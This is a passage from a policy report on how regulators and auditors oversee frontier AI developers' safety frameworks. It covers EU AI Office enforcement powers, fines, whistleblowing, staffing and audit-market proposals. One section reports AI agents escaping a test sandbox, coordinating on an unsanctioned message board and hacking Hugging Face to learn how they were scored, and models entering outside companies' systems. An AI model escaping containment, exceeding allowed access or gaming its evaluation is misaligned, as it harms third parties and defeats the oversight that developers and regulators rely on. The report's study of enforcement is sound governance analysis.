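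Suppose the tester tells the auditor anyway, and the biology company fires the tester a week later. The company says it fired the tester for breaking its confidentiality rules by forwarding attack logs, but the tester says it was for talking to the auditor.

Outsiders couldn't settle this without seeing the messages and the company's rules. The company may well have a legitimate rule about sharing confidential information outside the company, and an employee can break such a rule while talking to a legitimate auditor. But the effect on other staff wouldn't depend much on who was right. The next employee the auditor questioned would have a reason to check with a lawyer before answering, or to say less.

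Companies can reduce this risk before an audit begins. Homewood and colleagues suggest private interviews, anonymous reporting, whistleblower protection and a clear explanation of what confidentiality agreements allow. The most useful step would probably be to agree with the auditor on a written rule about what information employees may share and through which channel, and to give that rule to all staff. An employee who followed it would be safe, and the company could still act against one who sent secrets elsewhere.

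California's SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing critical safety risks if they report certain dangers or violations to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with the authority to deal with them. It does not mention private auditors. The law would probably protect a member of the biology company's safety team who told the attorney general about the missing 80 hours, but it might not protect someone who told only the auditor.

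## Acting on failure: the EU AI Office's powers and other sanctions

Suppose the AI Office learns of the auditor's finding about the missing 80 hours. The auditor could not make the biology company finish the test, but the office might be able to. Since 2 August 2026, the office has been able to demand documents and examine models, and the European Commission, which it is part of, has been able to restrict a model's sale and fine the company. By early December, the only actions they had announced were demands for information.

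### From a conversation to an order

The AI Office would probably start by talking to the company. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's WSGR Data Advisor reports that the office calls "technical compliance dialogues" its preferred initial tool, and may use its formal powers if the dialogues don't resolve its concerns. Those powers come from Articles 91, 92, 93 and 101 of the AI Act.

| Power | When the Commission or its AI Office can use it | What the company can do | Main limit |
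|---|---|---|---|
| Request for information (Article 91) | It needs the information to assess compliance | Ask for more time | The request must state its purpose, a deadline and the possible fines |
| Evaluation of the model (Article 92) | The documents are insufficient, or it is investigating a systemic risk to the EU | Object to the choice of outside experts | The office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states |
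| Corrective measures, restriction or withdrawal (Article 93) | Action is "necessary and appropriate" | Offer commitments instead | Ordering a company to reduce a systemic risk requires an evaluation first |
| Fine (Article 101) | The company broke the rules or refused a request, intentionally or negligently | Reply to the preliminary findings, read the file and go to court | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

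The biology company might first receive a request for its attack logs and approval emails. Its lawyers could write the reply, but the company would be responsible for any mistakes in it. Suppose the reply claims that the experts completed all 200 hours, but the logs add up to 120. The Commission could prove that the answer was false much more easily than it could prove a case against the company for an inadequate filter. To fine the company for the filter, it would have to show that the company had failed in its duty to reduce the risk, and experts could argue about that for months.

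If the documents aren't enough, the office can examine the model. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission's procedural rules, allows it to request the model's weights, its source code, access to the servers that run it, and every level of access that the company's employees have. The Commission can also make the company switch off logging, so outside experts could attack the biology filter for 200 hours without the company seeing what they tried.

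When the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider any contracts they have had with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months. This precaution is sensible, but it could rule out some of the few firms with relevant experience, because their main clients are AI companies.

Article 93 lets the Commission tell a company to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which deal mainly with documentation, copyright and representation in the EU. It doesn't mention Article 55, which contains the safety duties for systemic-risk models. To order the biology company to strengthen its filter, the Commission would need an evaluation that raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. Without an evaluation, it could still fine the company for breaching Article 55. Article 93 also doesn't require an evaluation before the Commission restricts or withdraws a model, though a company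 would presumably challenge a withdrawal order made without one.

The company can also offer commitments during its talks with the office, and the Commission can make them legally binding. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle a case by promising to change their behaviour. This may be the most useful power for reviewers of frameworks. The biology company's 200-hour rule is a promise in its own policy, which the Act doesn't directly enforce. If the company promised the Commission to complete 200 hours before every release, and the Commission made that promise binding, breaking it would have legal consequences and the Commission could reopen the case.

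All this could take too long if a dangerous model is already on sale. In urgent cases, the European Commission's procedural rules let it order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is a risk of serious damage to health or safety and the company appears to have broken the Act. A company might contest such an order on the grounds that Articles 91 to 93 don't mention interim measures and that the Commission wrote this power into its own rules. Still, an interim order is the only one of these tools that could plausibly stop a release within days.

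### What a fine would cost

The biology company has annual turnover of $2 billion, so the maximum fine is $60 million. The €15 million figure applies only to companies with turnover below €500 million. A start-up with turnover of €50 million could be fined up to 30% of a year's revenue. Christoph calculates that 3% of Alphabet's turnover would be more than €9 billion. He gives a lower ceiling of 1% for companies that withhold information or access, but Article 101 sets the same ceiling for every breach.

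The maximum fine of $60 million is about 11 days' revenue for the biology company. Five experts could have completed the missing 80 hours in two working days, so skipping them would not have been worth risking even a tenth of that fine. But following a framework can cost much more. If the company expected a new model to earn $100 million a month, holding it back for three months to build a better filter would cost $300 million, five times the maximum fine. The power to keep the model off the European market would then deter the company more than the fine.

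The company probably wouldn't have to pay the maximum fine if nobody had been hurt. The Commission has to consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, and any commitments the company made under the Code. It also has to show that the company acted intentionally or negligently. The tester who remembers stopping early because the release date had moved would be an important witness.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages. The company's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the whole file if they agree to keep it confidential. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* adds that AI companies have the procedural rights in the EU's general rules on product surveillance. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

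The Commission has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine. Each formal step in the investigation restarts that period, up to a normal maximum of ten years. If a breach ended in June 2027, the Commission could therefore impose a fine as late as June 2037, when the model would be long obsolete. A fine can punish a company and warn others, but it is a poor way to deal with a model that is dangerous now.

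### The Scientific Panel

Outside experts can help the AI Office notice dangers. In *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), the European Commission announced that it had appointed a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts. The Commission's list of members includes Yoshua Bengio, who helped write the Code's safety chapter, and Markus Anderljung, a co-author of the grading rubric. Members serve for two years and cannot work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence.

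The panel can send the office a formal warning called a qualified alert. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, it needs reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level or meets the conditions for classification as a systemic-risk model. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires a majority of the panel's members (at least 31 of the 60) to agree. Once the office has all the information it needs, it has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers or close the alert.

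An alert would be most useful when a company's paperwork looks fine. If the biology company's documents were complete but researchers had found an easy way around its filter, the panel could issue an alert and the office could go straight to an evaluation. The office can investigate a systemic risk without an alert, but as a public institution it would find it hard to ignore a warning from most of its own experts.

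The panel has no power to obtain documents from a company. If at least a third of the panel agrees, the member in charge of a task can ask the office to request them, but the office can refuse. Members may therefore have to vote on an alert using only public information and their own research. The 31-vote requirement protects companies from an alert based on one expert's theory, but it could also delay a warning that only a few specialists can assess.

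### The Hugging Face break-in

The AI Office's first big case began before it could enforce anything. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped from a cybersecurity test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated and published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) in August. METR found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The attacking agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how OpenAI scored the test.

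Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, says that OpenAI's staff noticed unusual communication during testing in May but let training continue. If that is right, a reviewer should ask what OpenAI's own rules required its staff to do then.

Other companies had similar incidents. Anthropic reported that a Claude model had gained access to three outside organisations during tests. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Google said in September that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies after guessing login details that it treated as part of the exercise.

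### Four months of questions

Reports disagree about when the first requests for information went out and who received them. Huxiu says that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed them on 29 August and that more than 30 providers received one. Other reports say that OpenAI and Anthropic received theirs in October. There may have been a general round in August and a more specific one later.

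Virkkunen's October speeches are a more reliable guide. On 9 October, she told the Scientific Panel that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The requests covered three topics, including whether companies run their models in environments that the models can't break out of. In Dublin five days later, she listed the topics as "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". Safety frameworks usually cover all of these, so the replies could be the first information the office has compelled companies to give about how they put their frameworks into practice.

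On the day of the Dublin speech, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reported that both companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but that the office had judged the documents insufficient. This is some evidence against relying on goodwill alone. A company can choose which documents to volunteer, but it risks a fine if it leaves something out of its response to a formal request.

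In November, the Commission asked both companies for more information on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) notes that the Commission also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. OpenAI had admitted in September that Astra was harder to monitor.

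Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, which could begin that month or slip to January. A spokesperson responded that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, according to The Next Web's *EU readies OpenAI and Anthropic probes over agent hacks, Bloomberg reports* (2026).

Four months without a formal case is not especially slow by the Commission's standards. Christoph compares the AI Act with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of that law's duties taking effect in 2023, but none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. Christoph thinks the cases still led platforms that had seen compliance as a formality to take it seriously.

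But AI companies can release several models in that time. In July, Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Chloé Touzet of SaferAI expected the first three to six months to "set the tone for years". In November, three campaigning organisations, with two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, urged EU leaders in an open letter to follow up the requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary. They also pointed out that the Act's strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

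The Commission also has to consider how the US government will react. When it announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". Nearly all the companies with the most capable models are American, so any serious enforcement of the AI Act is likely to cause a similar dispute. This could make the Commission less willing to impose a large fine, although it did fine Google.

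### Does the Act cover a model that is still being tested?

OpenAI and Anthropic may have a good legal defence, because their agents escaped during tests. Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before a company places it on the market or puts it into service, as Apollo Research notes. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Recital 25, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, says the law should not undermine research and development.

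Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He called it "a bit of a stretch" to say that an agent's escape meant the company had put it into service.

The Commission agrees that it can't police the testing phase itself. But an official told Euronews that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and then affects the EU market. The official said this had happened with Hugging Face. The company operates globally, and the break-in affected customers in the EU. According to Euronews, the Commission compares the escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory. Bloomberg's sources suggested a somewhat different argument, that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

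The virus comparison makes sense as policy, because a laboratory should certainly answer for a leak, but it doesn't show that the Act applies. OpenAI did not offer its agents to anybody in Europe. The Act denies the exemption to tests in real-world conditions, but that phrase seems to mean planned trials, and nobody planned this one.

The Commission has a better argument about models that a company's staff use for ordinary work before release. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a company can place a model on the market by building it into its own system and putting that system into service. Some purely internal uses are exempt, but the exemption doesn't cover systemic-risk models. Apollo Research argues that the Act could apply once a company releases a system internally, or once people in the EU use its output. *You Don't Have to Sell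 It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) also warns companies not to assume that a model is outside the Act because they never released it.

The table shows how these arguments might apply to the biology company.

| Situation | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| An unreleased model misbehaves in a test but doesn't get out | Exempt | Exempt |
| An unreleased model escapes from a test and disables a hospital's equipment in Lyon | Exempt | Covered |
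| Staff in Paris use an unreleased model every day to write code | Exempt if the work counts as research or development | Probably covered |
| The company tests a model that is already on sale in Europe | Covered | Covered |

The dispute affects much of what companies commit to in their frameworks. Automated AI research and misalignment can become dangerous while a model is still inside the company, so frameworks include precautions for that period. On the narrow reading, if a company ignored those precautions, the AI Office could do little until the company put the model on the European market. By then the company might have been using a dangerous model for months.

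The Commission's position on escapes fills only part of this gap. If two companies are equally careless in securing their test environments but only one company's agent escapes, only that company faces an investigation. The rule may also discourage companies from looking for escapes that nobody outside has noticed. According to Euronews, the Scientific Panel's experts have raised concerns that many incidents may go unreported.

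A company's duty to report escapes is also uncertain. Herbosch (2026), a member of the Scientific Panel, argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI's incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

The office could reduce the problem by asking about internal testing when a company brings a model to market. The biology company would then have to explain how it had contained the model during training, and what had gone wrong, before it could expect a smooth launch in Europe. This wouldn't help with a model the company never released, but California's quarterly summaries of risks from internal use should cover it.

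If the Commission fines the companies, they will almost certainly raise the exemption in court. A judgment would settle the question but could take years. Lawmakers could settle it more directly by extending the safety duties to internal use of the most capable models, with an exception for small experiments.

### Lawsuits in the United States

California has gone further than the EU over the Hugging Face break-in. On 16 November 2026, the state sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*). The suit doesn't depend on whether OpenAI had placed a model on the European market, so the EU's research exemption is no defence.

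The allegation is mainly about adequacy. If the case goes to trial, a court may have to consider what a careful company would have done to contain its agents. No American agency has the job of deciding that in advance. The case could also reveal internal documents, because each side in an American lawsuit can demand records from the other, but a settlement could keep most of them private. Courts also usually get involved only after something has gone wrong.

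Under California's SB 53, the attorney general could act against the biology company by showing that it promised 200 hours of testing and completed 120, without having to prove that the shorter test was unsafe. This is a simpler case to prove than the EU's, but California's maximum penalty is $1 million, compared with the EU's $60 million. The California penalty would matter little to a developer that expected to earn $100 million a month from a model, unless the bad publicity drove customers away.

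New York's and Illinois's attorneys general will gain similar powers as their laws take effect. The attorneys general in all three states are elected, so they probably have more reason to pursue a famous break-in than to spend a year on 80 missing hours that harmed nobody.

A legal non-profit sued OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging that the break-in violated California's computer crime law. OpenAI called the suit completely without merit. On 14 October, the Federal Trade Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents about safety incidents, according to an Axios report cited by Bot Mutiny. The agency had confirmed two weeks earlier that it was investigating several AI companies over possible harm to consumers.

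OpenAI therefore faces questions about the events of the same summer from Brussels, California, a federal agency and a private plaintiff. With four parties asking, something important is less likely to be missed. But OpenAI's lawyers will check every answer for its effect on the other cases, which could make the company less forthcoming with all four.

### Bodies that cannot punish anyone

UK AISI, CAISI and the FMF cannot impose sanctions themselves. If UK AISI broke a model's biology filter after 90 hours and the company released the model anyway, the institute could tell ministers or publish the result. CAISI could tell the White House. The Commerce Department could then use export controls, as it did with Mythos and Fable, though those controls are not a penalty for breaking a framework.

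The FMF could exclude a member from its private exchange of threat information, but this might make everyone less safe because that company would no longer hear about new jailbreaks.

A body that can't impose sanctions can still produce evidence for one that can. If UK AISI gave the biology company a report on the weaknesses in its filter, the AI Office could ask the company for that report under Article 91, and a refusal could lead to a fine. Once the AI Office had the report, the company would find it much harder to claim that it hadn't known about the weaknesses. The company might also be more reluctant to invite UK AISI to test its next model.

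## Staff, money and access: whether each reviewer can do the work

The AI Office can demand the biology company's attack logs, but its staff have to read them, along with the papers of every other company it supervises. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) counted 36 people in the responsible unit in late July. Before enforcement began, Virkkunen said in a reply to the European Parliament that the AI safety unit had over 40 people, most with technical backgrounds, out of more than 140 in the whole office (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). People may have left between the two counts, or the counts may include different posts.

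The safety unit shares enforcement with a unit for regulation and compliance. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* gives their combined staff as 71.

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is much larger. It lists more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding. According to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), the government promised it another £120 million in October 2026. That is nearly two years of funding at the present rate.

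CAISI gets $10 million of the $55 million that Congress gave NIST for AI, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), a letter to congressional appropriators. That is about one-ninth of the British institute's £66 million budget (about $89 million at the October exchange rate), though an Associated Press story carried by ABC News gives the fraction as about one-eighth. IFP, a Washington think tank, put the centre's funding at $15 million for the 2026 financial year because it counted part of a government loan, but the loan covered only the period up to September.

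IFP also estimates that one technical employee costs the centre about $350,000 a year, including overheads. Ten million dollars would therefore pay for at most 28 technical staff, if none of it went to computing or other employees.

| Body | Staff | Money | Access to unreleased models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office | 36 to 40 or more in the safety unit; 71 in both enforcement units (mid-2026) | €46.5 million for the whole office (reported in 2025) | Legal power to demand models, but its reach before release is disputed |
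| UK AISI | More than 100 technical; about 250 in total (August 2025) | £66 million a year, before the October increase | By agreement |
| CAISSI | At most about 28 technical, estimated from its budget | $10 million a year (November 2026) | By agreement, including in classified settings |
| FMF | Draws on its members' experts | $3 million in revenue (2025 financial year) | Does no testing |
| METR's team at Anthropic | About 2.5 full-time from August to October 2026; six people since | No fee from Anthropic | "Employee-like", with some redactions |

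### How much work the staff can do

If 15 companies need review, the top of the range that the chairs of the Code's safety chapter had in mind, and each releases three major models a year, there would be 15 frameworks to review, and 45 models a year. OpenAI and Anthropic have each released at least four versions of their strongest models in 2026, but smaller developers probably release fewer.

Suppose also that reviewing a framework takes ten staff-weeks (one person working for ten weeks, or ten people for one) and that testing a model takes 30. METR's recent study of a single threshold at Anthropic took about 28 staff-weeks. Suppose, finally, that each employee works 44 weeks a year and spends half of them on reviews and the rest on research, building tests and meetings.

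The table shows how many models each body could test in a year after reviewing all 15 frameworks. Reviewing frameworks isn't part of UK AISI's or CAISI's job, but counting that work for all three bodies makes them easier to compare.

| | AI Office safety unit | UK AISI | CAISSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff assumed | 36 | 100 | 28 |
| Staff-weeks available | 792 | 2,200 | 616 |
| Models tested, if every job takes half as long as assumed | 47 | 141 | 36 |
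| Models tested, as assumed | 21 | 68 | 15 |
| Models tested, if every job takes twice as long | 8 | 31 | 5 |

All three bodies could review the 15 frameworks in every case. Even at 20 staff-weeks per framework, the reviews would take less than half of CAISSI's time. The bottleneck is testing, because CAISSI could not test all 45 models in any of the cases, and the AI Office could do so only if tests were quick.

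The last row may be closest to the truth. UK AISI tested just over 30 models in about two years, up to the end of 2025, or roughly 15 a year. If the AI Office tested models at the same rate per person, its 36 staff would manage five or six a year. This comparison understates UK AISI's rate per person a little, because it had fewer people at the start and does a lot of research besides testing. CAISI had completed 40 evaluations by May 2026, or about 16 a year since its creation. That is close to the middle row, though some of the evaluations may have been narrow.

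The work also arrives unevenly. A test that takes 30 staff-weeks and has to finish in three weeks needs ten people. If three companies released models in the same month, the AI Office would need 30 of its 36 staff for the tests alone.

Checking adherence could take even longer. If each company has five thresholds, and each threshold needs as much work as METR put into one, covering all 15 companies would take about 2,060 staff-weeks, more than two and a half times the staff time the AI Office's safety unit has. Later reviews would be quicker because the reviewers would already know the company, but the office would still have to review only a few companies or leave most of this work to auditors.

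California's and New York's offices have far less work, because their laws mainly give them reports to read. If fifteen companies each sent a summary of internal risks every three months, that would make 60 summaries a year. If each took one person a week to read, two people could read them all, though they would need help to tell whether a summary had left out something important.

### What the reviewers say they need

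The Commission hopes to add about 40 contract staff to the two enforcement units during 2027. If half of them joined the safety unit, it could test 36 of the 45 models under the middle assumption, or 15 if everything took twice as long.

Christoph reports that Pour Demain, a think tank, has recommended having at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030. With that many people, the office could test all 45 models even in the slowest case. But if the number of models grows to the hundreds that the Code's safety chairs warned of, nobody could test them all at this depth. The office would have to decide which models deserve a full test, and making that choice well would also take staff.

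Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, called in 2024 for at least 200 people in the two units, but the planned recruitment would bring them to about 111. The office also polices banned uses of AI, handles complaints, and oversees AI products built by the maker of the underlying model. Staff may therefore spend less than the assumed half of their time on frameworks and tests of the most advanced models.

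IFP estimates that a minimal version of the American centre would cost $26 million a year. That would pay for basic tests of new American and foreign models for the most serious risks, such as weapons and cyberattacks. It estimates that a centre able to do everything in the administration's AI Action Plan would cost $84 million. IFP wants a bigger centre, so its estimates aren't neutral, but it published its method and compared its staffing figures with those of UK AISI and similar bodies.

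The administration has accepted part of the argument. In January 2026 Kratsios told Congress that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources", as FedScoop (2026) reported. NIST's *Budget updates and discussion* (2026) proposes raising CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million in the 2027 financial year. That is about enough for IFP's minimal version. IFP points out that the administration prepared the budget request before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 came out.

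### Computing power and secrets

Testers with too little computing power can underestimate a model, and UK AISI warned in July that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). Testing a few models properly would often be better than spreading a small budget over many.

UK AISI has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. CAISI would have roughly $680,000 for computing if it spent the same share of its $10 million as IFP's cost model does, about 7%. Spread over 15 tests, that is $45,000 each. A criminal group that expected to extort millions from a hospital could easily spend more than that on a single attack.

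CAISI has better access to secret information. IFP expects it to develop tests for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons risks with the departments of Energy and Homeland Security, so it could use their experts without hiring them. UK AISI also has staff with national security backgrounds, including its interim director, a former chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ. US secrecy law may prevent the AI Office from seeing the most sensitive results.

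### Pay and hiring rules

More funding alone would not fill the posts. In autumn 2025, Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the office was advertising salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, on which EU staff pay little tax. Technical staff at leading AI companies can easily earn more than $1 million a year. The US pay scale that IFP used ends at about $195,000, though special rules allow the centre to pay senior researchers more. UK AISI can also pay more than is usual in the civil service.

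No government will match the companies' salaries, so all three bodies depend on people who accept a pay cut because they care about the work. The AI Office shrinks that group further by hiring only EU citizens, while UK AISI can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs. Hiring at the AI Office takes several months, and some candidates have taken other jobs while they waited.

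Senior posts have been especially slow to fill. The AI Office had no head of AI safety for its first 18 months, until December 2025, according to *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Applications for the post of lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but it was still empty a year later. Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, had taken the post by the time enforcement began.

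The new posts may not help much. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) offers one-year contracts, extendable to six years at most, and the Commission may postpone or cancel the recruitment if the budget falls short. Those terms could deter a security specialist with a permanent job from moving to Brussels. The call also covers lawyers, paralegals and operations staff, so the number of new testers will be well below 40. The office needs these other staff to track deadlines and build cases that will survive in court.

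### People who change sides

Reviewers and companies often hire from the same small group of people. UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead OpenAI's governance team, and its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, came from Google DeepMind. The AI Office's safety unit has hired from Google and UK AISI, and at least two people left the office for UK AISI in 2025. Moves between the two public bodies hardly help Europe and Britain as a whole, because both are understaffed.

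Former company staff are valuable because they know what companies leave out of their reports. Someone who had run attacks on filters at a developer would probably know to ask the biology company about who decided the testing was finished, and when. But they may have old friends at the developer, or shares in it.

Moves from a reviewer to a company are harder to deal with. An employee on a one-year contract has good reason to think about the next job, which may well be at a company under review. Suppose the AI Office's only expert on biology filters joins a company halfway through the office's investigation of it. The office would lose the person who understood the case, and the company would have an employee who knows what the office has found. A waiting period before such moves would help, but it would put off some applicants and be rather harsh on someone whose contract the Commission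 had chosen not to renew. Longer contracts would help more.

### Hiring outsiders to do the tests

The AI Office could also pay private firms to run tests. If supervising an outside test took six staff-weeks, instead of the 30 needed to run one in-house, the safety unit could cover all 45 models in 270 staff-weeks and have plenty of time left. At IFP's rate of $350,000 a year per employee, the outside work would cost about $240,000 per test, or $11 million for all 45. That is more than CAISI's annual allocation, and private firms would probably charge more than the government's own cost.

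There may not be enough firms to hire. Christoph describes the supply of independent evaluators qualified to assess the most advanced models as even thinner than the unit that would hire them. If the AI Office, the American centre and six companies all look for help at once, they will compete for the same people.

The office also has to know enough to judge what it buys. If a contractor reports that the biology filter withstood 200 hours of attacks, somebody at the office should be able to tell whether the attacks were any good. It therefore makes sense to contract out test runs before test design, and to keep some staff who still run tests themselves.

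IFP suggests cheaper stopgaps for CAISSI, such as borrowing staff from other agencies or selling evaluations to them. It doesn't think these would be enough for even the minimal version of the centre.

### What a shortage looks like

A small office can send out questions quickly. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August, three weeks after the office gained its powers. Mätzler's firm represents AI providers, so this date is probably more reliable than reports that give later ones. Providers of systemic-risk models got extra questions about their safety duties.

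Reading the companies' answers takes longer. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July, but in November the Commission was still asking how many incidents there had been. The staff may have been overloaded, or the first answers may have been poor. An office with more engineers could at least have found the gaps sooner.

A small budget also leaves CAISI less room to test for anything beyond weapons and cyberattacks, which its remit already favours. A framework's commitments on misalignment could then go untested because nobody had time. Readers of the published reports might not notice, since a report on a model's hacking ability looks complete even if nobody tested anything else.

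A reviewer who is short of time will rely more on the company's own summary. The AI Office can ask for the raw attack logs, but with 45 Model Reports to read in a year, its staff will be tempted to accept a company's statement that its filter passed expert testing. They would do better to pick a few claims at random from each report and demand the underlying records. The companies wouldn't know which claims the office would check, so they would have to get all of them right.

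## Dividing the work: proposals for who should do what

An office that can check only a few claims in each Model Report has to rely on others to check the rest. Researchers, companies and lawmakers have proposed several ways to divide the work. They disagree mainly about how much of it private firms should do and who should choose and supervise them.

### A rule drawn from other industries

Governments and private firms already share the work of checking aircraft, medical software and company accounts. In *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compared nine such systems, most of them American, and drew on them to suggest who should audit AI. They split each audit into three steps: developing a method, collecting evidence and judging it.

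Public bodies did more of this work where an accident could badly hurt outsiders, the risks were uncertain, checking was expensive, and auditors had to see sensitive information. In aviation, public bodies take part in all three steps. Radio devices do less harm when they fail, so private firms collect and judge the evidence, and the government mostly checks the firms.

Stein and colleagues therefore recommend that governments run the most dangerous tests themselves, especially those that need deep access to a model. Private firms could run simpler tests and audit a company's governance and security, under public supervision. In the biology example, government testers would attack the filter, because a successful attack might produce real help with a pathogen. A private auditor could count the hours in the logs.

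This rule works only if people agree on how dangerous AI is. The study scored each industry from 1 to 3 on its risks, market concentration and similar conditions. A higher score suggests more public involvement. Finance scored 1.5, aviation 2.43 and cybersecurity at nuclear plants 2.66. Advanced AI could score from 1.7 to 2.86. Someone who thinks the risks are modest could use the same rule to justify leaving nearly everything to private auditors, though this year's break-ins make that harder to justify for cyberattack risks.

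The study also shows only who audits each industry, not how well the audits work. A government might inspect aircraft itself mostly because it always has.

### Who should design the tests

Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues apply similar reasoning to test design in their memo *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* A government institute can design a test alone, work with contractors, pay outsiders to do it independently, or leave it to the AI company. They would first identify who has the necessary skills, money, model access and security clearance, and among those prefer whoever would be quick and sufficiently independent. A company's conflict of interest matters less if a public body could tell that the company's test didn't work.

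Who should test for biological risks can depend on the test. Testing whether a model gives detailed instructions for an advanced weapon may require classified information, so the memo assigns it to government institutes. For trials of whether a model helps people with unclassified information, the memo recommends funding several outside groups and possibly requiring companies to develop tests too. The biology company's trial with 100 novices is of this kind.

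Paying several groups could expose a badly designed test. Suppose one group chooses a planning task so easy that 60% of novices complete it with only a search engine. No model could double that rate, so none could cross the company's threshold. A group using a harder task would probably notice the problem.

Stein and Trager worked on both papers, so the agreement between them is weaker evidence than it looks.

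### Licensed private regulators

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, would give private firms a much larger role. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), they argue that current AI rules have a "technical deficit" because they call for fair or robust systems without defining either quality in measurable terms. Canada's toy rules, by contrast, specify how to hold a plush toy's fabric to a flame, and how far and how fast the flame may travel.

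Governments usually expect standards bodies to supply this kind of detail. Hadfield and Clark think that creates a "democratic deficit", because it leaves political choices to committees made up largely of industry engineers. The public often has to pay to read the resulting standards. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for 14 international AI standards.

Their alternative, set out earlier in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), is for governments to decide what outcomes they want and license several private regulators to achieve them. Every developer would have to hire one. For example, a government might rule that no model may raise novices' success rate by more than five percentage points, and let each regulator decide how to measure the increase and keep it within the limit. A regulator that failed to achieve the outcome would lose its licence.

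The proposal is attractive because elected governments would choose the acceptable level of risk, while private regulators that can pay high salaries and change their methods quickly would do the technical work. But developers would have an obvious reason to hire the most lenient regulator, and the government would struggle to identify it. A city can judge a restaurant inspector by how many diners fall ill, but ten years without an engineered pandemic would be little evidence of how good a biology regulator was. To judge a regulator, the government would have to repeat some of its tests, which would require its own experts.

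How the government pays regulators also matters. *Both eyes open* (2023) uses game theory to model a regulatory market, and warns against rewarding regulators only when they catch unsafe behaviour. Companies would adjust to how hard the regulators were looking, and the regulators would have little reason to develop better methods. The paper recommends always rewarding regulators unless the government finds that they missed something they should have caught.

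### California's version

California adopted part of this idea on 9 September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing. SB 813 sets up a system of independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). The state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to certify the verifiers (Stan, *California is deciding who may verify AI*, 2026). From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may assess the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026).

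Levi and colleagues explain that Illinois requires audits from 1 January 2028 or from 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. The first Illinois audits could therefore begin a year before California's register is ready.

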